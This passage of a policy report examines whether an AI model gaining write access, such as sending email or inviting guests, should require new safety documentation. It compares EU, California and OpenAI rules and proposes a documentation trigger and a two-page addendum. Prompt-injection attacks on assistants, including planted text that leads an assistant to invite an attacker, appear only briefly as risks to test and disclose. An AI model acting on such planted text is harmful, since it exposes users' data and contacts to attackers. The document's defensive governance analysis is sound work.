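The Index also shows that counting system cards can overstate how well products are documented. Because it describes products, one with a card counts as documented even if the developer later adds tools that the card does not cover. The Index's entry on ChatGPT agent relies on the July 2025 card for the product's safeguards, but it also records "full MCP support" through custom connections. OpenAI introduced write tools for those connections two months after it published the card.

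## Should write access by itself require new safety documentation?

Most rules on AI safety documentation apply to new models and to catastrophic harm. Email sending in ChatGPT involved neither, which may be why OpenAI could launch it with so little documentation. Requiring documentation whenever a feature gains write access would take a new rule or a stricter reading of an existing one.

### What current rules require

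OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main voluntary commitment on severe risks, applies to any new or updated release that might reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. A change to how people use an existing model, such as "significant new features", can count as such a release if it makes OpenAI's earlier reports on the model "no longer reasonably applicable".

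Email sending could easily count as a significant new feature, but the framework tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. An email to the wrong client would also fall far below its threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Write access could still matter for a very capable model. The framework allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the permissions or output channels it would need to cause harm. If OpenAI relied on that argument and then gave the model a sending tool, it would have to reconsider. This became a more practical concern in September 2026, when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. Even so, the reports go to an internal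 group, and OpenAI promises to publish its findings only for "major deployments".

OpenAI plans to revise the framework and, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), commits to better reflecting the environments in which future models operate. An assistant's environment includes the accounts it can change, so a revised framework could give more weight to tools.

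The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a rule about write access. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with parts of the EU AI Act. Under the code, a developer must update its report on a model if its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable have been "materially undermined". The code's examples include "access to additional tools" and changes in how the developer builds the model into products. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before release.

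A sending tool is an additional tool, but whether it requires an update depends on its risks. The Code is concerned with systemic risks and requires every developer to consider four of these: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A tool that let an assistant message millions of strangers might affect the assessment of manipulation, but one that sometimes invites the wrong colleague to a meeting would not. The developer sends its full report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

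OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies these rules. The company will update a report if, for example, the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This could cover a connection to email, though again only for systemic risks.

The Code requires a new report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and *affordances* are unchanged. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, including which tools it can use. The similar exemption in OpenAI's framework mentions only capabilities. On a literal reading, a new sending tool would rule out the exemption under the Code but not under OpenAI's framework.

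The EU AI Act also has a rule on "substantial modification" of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. An assistant that tidies an inbox would not normally be high-risk. If a company sold an assistant for ranking job applicants and later let it reject them by email, the change might count. The company would then need a new assessment, which is different from publishing test results.

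California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The National Law Review reports that this requirement is now in effect. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but elsewhere it refers to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". This suggests that its drafters were thinking of further training, whereas adding a tool doesn't change the model itself.

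Even if a new tool counted, the report would contain little about everyday mistakes. Every covered developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 lets a developer set a stricter rule for itself. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified" enough to require disclosure. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, but the document does not use that phrase. OpenAI could add which new tools it would count as a substantial modification. The EU Code similarly lets developers choose when to run lighter tests on a model, and they can base that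 choice on the model's affordances. A developer could therefore choose to run these tests when a model gains write access.

### The argument for a read-to-write trigger

A defender of a read-to-write trigger could reconstruct the argument from four claims:

- Write access lets an assistant fail in ways that the tests in its model's system card do not cover.
- Customers, researchers and officials cannot judge those failures from a release note.
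- Anyone with a list of a feature's tools can check whether it has write access, so a developer would have little room to argue that the rule does not apply.
- A short addendum costs little.

All four have some truth to them, but they support a narrower rule better than one that covers every new write.

### Failures that a model's card does not cover

Suppose an assistant gains permission to create calendar events and invite guests. The model's card may report how often the model asks before sending a high-stakes message, but probably not how often the assistant picks the wrong one of two colleagues called Maria, or whether people notice when it does. These errors depend on the company's contact list and the design of the approval request, as well as on the model.

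The developer could reply that the approval request already addresses the risk. In a connected app, the software can hold every invitation until the user approves it, so confirmation recall is effectively 100%. The earlier formula for errors that get past a gate then simplifies to *b*(1 − *v*), where *b* is the number of harmful errors per 100 tasks and *v* is the share of bad actions that users notice.

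If a company's staff use the assistant to arrange 10,000 meetings a month and it picks a wrong guest for 1% of them, it will make that mistake for 100 meetings a month.

| Share of wrong guests that users notice (*v*) | Wrong invitations sent each month |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5 |
| 60% | 40 |
| 20% | 80 |

The middle row uses the rate from Yan's participants, who stopped 60% of unrequested actions when asked about each one. People might stop misdirected invitations more or less often than that. A company might accept five mistakes a month but not 80, and it can't find out which to expect without testing this approval request on real people.

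The developer has a better reply if the model's card already includes relevant tests. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic workplace software, and an addendum for a calendar feature could refer to those results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is a precedent, since it describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card. This makes a good case for short addenda, but the developer would still have to say which earlier results apply to the new feature and which don't, because a customer can't work that out from the two documents.

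If a developer relies on an approval request to justify less testing and later removes the request, it should have to revisit that justification. A rule based only on write access would not require this.

### Release notes and the risk of too many addenda

Companies write release notes for people who want to use a feature. On September 29, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that Enterprise customers could set up team tasks, which run on a schedule and can post a weekly project update to an approved Slack channel. The note covers who can edit a task and how to get started, but not how often updates include mistakes or confidential information, even though nobody may be watching when a scheduled update goes out.

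However, if every new write capability required an addendum, few people would read them all. Between September 10 and October 26, OpenAI published more than 30 notices for its Enterprise and Edu customers. Most concerned administration, pricing or models. By a rough count, five gave ChatGPT a new way to change something outside the conversation, such as editing a Word document. At that rate, OpenAI would publish about 40 addenda a year for these customers alone.

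A specialist could manage forty short documents, but the administrator of a school's ChatGPT account probably couldn't. The important ones would also be harder to find. Someone who had read five addenda about reminders and document formatting might skip the sixth, on sending email from a shared mailbox. Approval requests have the same problem when an assistant asks too often.

Requiring an addendum for each outside service would be far worse. Claude's directory had more than 950 servers by July 2026. If 58% of them included a tool that can act, as in Stein's larger collection, Anthropic would need about 550 addenda for services it mostly did not build. It would make more sense to require one document when a developer first lets its assistant use outside write tools, explaining how the developer vets those tools and what happens when one is mislabeled.

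Developers could also group related tools, with one addendum covering creating, moving and cancelling meetings, since the likely errors and the people affected are much the same. For a minor write action, the developer could explain in a sentence in the release note why it did not think an addendum was necessary. If the developer was wrong, customers would at least know what it had assumed.

The risk of overwhelming readers with documentation is therefore a convincing reason not to require a full addendum for every feature with write access, but a much weaker reason to leave a feature that can email strangers undocumented.

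### How clear the line is

Write access is easier to check than most alternatives. A customer can find out whether a Gmail connection can send messages by looking for a sending tool in its list of tools. Deciding whether a model has been "substantially modified" requires someone to judge how much change is substantial. SB 53 favours tests that are easy to check. When California's Department of Technology reviews which companies and models the law should cover, it must consider whether outsiders could verify the answer.

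A documentation trigger based on write access would be clear, but it would miss leaks through web visits, as the read/write rule did in Waghmare and Sufi's replay. A developer could close much of this gap by also requiring documentation for any new way to send information to a place that outsiders control. This is still fairly easy to check, though it takes more thought than looking for the word "send".

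A more basic problem is that a connection can go from read-only to write access only once. Claude's Gmail connection could save drafts by July 2026 and send email in August. A rule requiring new documentation only when a connection first gains write access would have applied to saving drafts, which reach nobody, but not to the riskier step of sending email.

Developers could exploit this. A company that wanted to avoid attention could launch a calendar feature that only adds private events, publish a reassuring addendum, and a month later let the feature invite guests. If the rule covered only large changes, the company could split a large change into small ones, with separate releases for inviting one colleague, a group, and people outside the company.

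The best answer is to compare each release with the developer's last documented version, however many releases came in between. If the last addendum covered private events, inviting outsiders is a large change, even if the developer made it over three releases. The EU Code's six-monthly updates similarly require a developer to consider everything that has changed since its last report.

Some changes would be hard to classify even then. In September 2026 OpenAI let team owners turn on a shared connection to a service, so that members no longer each had to connect the same account. The account behind the connection determines what a task can do. ChatGPT may gain no new tool, but a junior employee could now set up a task that acts through an account with more authority than their own. A test based on write access would miss this change unless it also covered who could use that access.

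### Whether addenda would slow releases

A developer that updates its product every week could reasonably worry about delays. The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests of systemic risk. If every new write tool triggered a similar process, a finished calendar feature could wait a month for release. Customers might also have to wait for a bug fix that made approval requests clearer.

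A feature addendum would need much narrower tests. OpenAI took this approach to the most severe risks when it launched Operator. It reran the two existing tests that it judged browser use could plausibly affect, one on biological research tools and one on acquiring resources such as computing power. It carried over the ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity from GPT-4o, Operator's base model. For a calendar feature, the developer might not need to rerun any tests of weapons knowledge.

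Another way to avoid delay is to publish the documentation after the launch. OpenAI released an update meant to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress on October 3, and published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers it, on October 27. That order seems acceptable for a change meant to make an existing product safer. It would be less suitable for a sending tool, because the first customers would have to decide whether to turn it on without the results, and they could not recall anything it had sent before the results came out.

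A sensible compromise would be to require the addendum before launch if the feature can take consequential actions, and to allow 30 days otherwise. SB 53 already gives large developers 30 days to publish a changed safety framework, so companies have procedures for meeting that deadline.

Competition may be a bigger obstacle than the work. If one company reports that its assistant picks the wrong recipient once in 200 emails and a rival reports nothing, some customers will choose the rival, even if the rival's assistant makes the mistake twice as often. A company that expects this has a reason not to measure the rate. A voluntary rule would therefore work best if several large developers adopted it together, or if big customers refused to buy without the figures.

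A rule that applied only to new tools could also encourage less safe designs. A developer might give an assistant one broad tool, such as control of a browser, document it once, and then add new uses for years without adding a tool. Narrow tools are usually safer, because an administrator can turn off sending and leave drafting on. The rule should not make narrow tools more work to document than broad ones, which is another reason to let developers cover a group of narrow tools in one addendum.

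### Four triggers compared

A rule could require new safety documentation for any new write access, only for new actions that would have severe consequences if wrong or be hard to undo, for looser confirmation requirements, or only for a new model. The table applies each rule to four real changes at OpenAI and one hypothetical feature.

| Change | Any new write access | Severe or hard-to-undo actions | Looser gate | New model |
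|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer mode, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Write actions in Google and Microsoft apps, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, because of meeting invitations | No | No |
| New default for app permissions, June 2026 | No | No | Probably | No |
| A feature that only creates private reminders | Yes | Usually not | No | No |

A new-model trigger would cover only Operator. This trigger is also the closest to what OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of safety news, includes two such documents from October 2026: an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. The trigger is still worth keeping because a new model can change error rates in every feature that uses it. Operator's confirmation and refusal rates changed when it moved from GPT-4o to o3, even though it gained no new powers. However, the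 trigger does not cover anything a developer builds between models.

Requiring a safety addendum for any write access would cover the three launches that gave ChatGPT or Operator new powers. It would also cover the reminders, whose usual failure is arriving on the wrong day, but it would miss the June change, when ChatGPT stopped asking about some of the changes it made in other companies' systems.

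A trigger for severe or hard-to-undo actions handles the reminders better, but someone has to judge which actions count. OpenAI counted a misdated medication reminder among Operator's more serious errors, and a general reminder feature will sometimes remind people to take medicine even if its developer didn't intend it to. "Usually not" in the table is therefore a judgement, and a developer that wants to avoid paperwork has a reason to judge in its own favour.

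A fixed list of actions that require new documentation would leave developers less discretion. The list could include contacting other people, spending money, deleting data that the user cannot restore, and changing who has access to something. As with write access, an outsider could check for most of these by looking at a feature's tools. The list would be somewhat crude, since it would cover an assistant that can email only the user's spouse but miss a medication reminder unless someone added health. But it would focus attention on the features most likely to hurt someone, and a developer could not avoid the requirement by describing a bank transfer as routine.

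Only a looser-gate trigger would cover the June change. The table's entry is "probably" because the effect depended on a customer's earlier settings. For example, a company whose staff had been approving every action in Jira gave ChatGPT more freedom if it switched to the June default, even though ChatGPT gained no new tool. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in most of its apps would also set off this trigger.

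This trigger should also cover safeguards other than approval requests. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said it might later revisit watch mode, the limits on the terminal's network access and its decision to turn off memory. OpenAI had turned memory off so that a prompt injection could not steal what ChatGPT remembered. This is the least obvious safeguard of the three, because remembering a user's preferences sounds harmless. Turning memory back on would still have removed a protection described in the system card, and readers of the card would want to know.

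Gates change constantly and often invisibly. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has been able to adjust when a model asks for confirmation by editing its written policy. Publishing an addendum for every reworded sentence would be excessive. A workable threshold would require one when a change means the product, on its default settings, no longer asks before some kind of action on the fixed list. A user who chooses a looser setting would not trigger this requirement, but a developer who made that setting the default or offered it for the first time would.

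None of the four triggers is enough alone. The most defensible rule would require an addendum if a feature gains an action on the fixed list, gains a new way to send private information to outsiders, or loses a default safeguard for either. New models would still get their own cards or addenda. Under this rule, OpenAI would have documented all four of its changes in the table, assuming the June default loosened the gate for some customers. The reminders would need only a sentence in a release note.

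Write access would still be useful as a first check. If a feature can't change anything outside the conversation or send information to outsiders, and no safeguard has changed, the developer can stop there. If it can, someone should compare its tools with the list before launch and record the decision. Write access alone is enough reason to make that comparison, but not to require two pages of test results.

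### A two-page addendum

The addendum should answer the questions a careful customer would ask before turning on a feature. The table outlines an addendum for an assistant that can create meetings and invite guests.

| Part | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| What changed | The launch date, the new tools, which plans have them and whether they are on by default |
| Who could be harmed | Guests who receive private details, people mentioned in the invitation, and colleagues whose time is wasted |
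| What the user can undo | The event can be cancelled, but the assistant cannot recall an invitation someone has read |
| Mistakes | How often it chose the wrong guest, time or calendar, and how many cases the developer tested |
| Approval | When it asks, what the request displays, how often it asks needlessly and how often people notice a wrong guest |
| Attacks | How often text planted in an email led it to invite an attacker |
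| Limits | Any cap on the number of guests and any setting that blocks outside addresses |
| Earlier results | Which tests in the model's card still apply |

Most of this would fit on the first page. The second could hold the test results and a short description of the method. In OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, one compact table lists three risks (prompt injection, mistakes by the agent and harmful requests) beside the safeguards against each. A reader can see at once if a risk has only one safeguard, which is harder to spot in several pages of prose.

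The row on attacks matters even for a calendar, because an invitation can carry an attacker's message, as Owiredu-Ashley's test showed. The developer does not need to publish the wording of attacks that worked. OpenAI withheld the details of attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid helping future attackers, but it still reported how often the model resisted the attacks.

The number of test cases matters as much as the error rate. If an assistant chooses the right guests in all of 300 representative tasks, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. The developer would need about 3,000 tasks without a mistake to support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000. Eight or ten successful trials provide very little evidence about the reliability of a feature that people will use thousands of times a day.

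Testing whether people notice mistakes would take more effort because it needs volunteers. With 200 people who each see one wrong invitation among several correct ones, the developer could estimate the share who notice to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a good approval request from a bad one. The participants should not know that the test is about wrong guests, or they will check for them much more carefully than people do at work.

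Readers would also need a way to check what the developer counted as an error. Under the EU Code (Samwald et al.), developers give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant model test. A public addendum could include the same kind of sample, with made-up names and addresses. If an invitation marked correct contained a paragraph from a confidential email, readers would learn that the test checked only the guest list.

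Finally, the addendum should have a version number and a list of changes, as the EU Code requires for model reports. Suppose the developer later raises the limit from 20 guests to 500. The tools would have the same names and the assistant would still ask before sending, but one careless approval could now send an invitation to an entire company. The developer could add a dated line about the new limit, rerun the tests that involve large groups, and leave the rest of the document unchanged.
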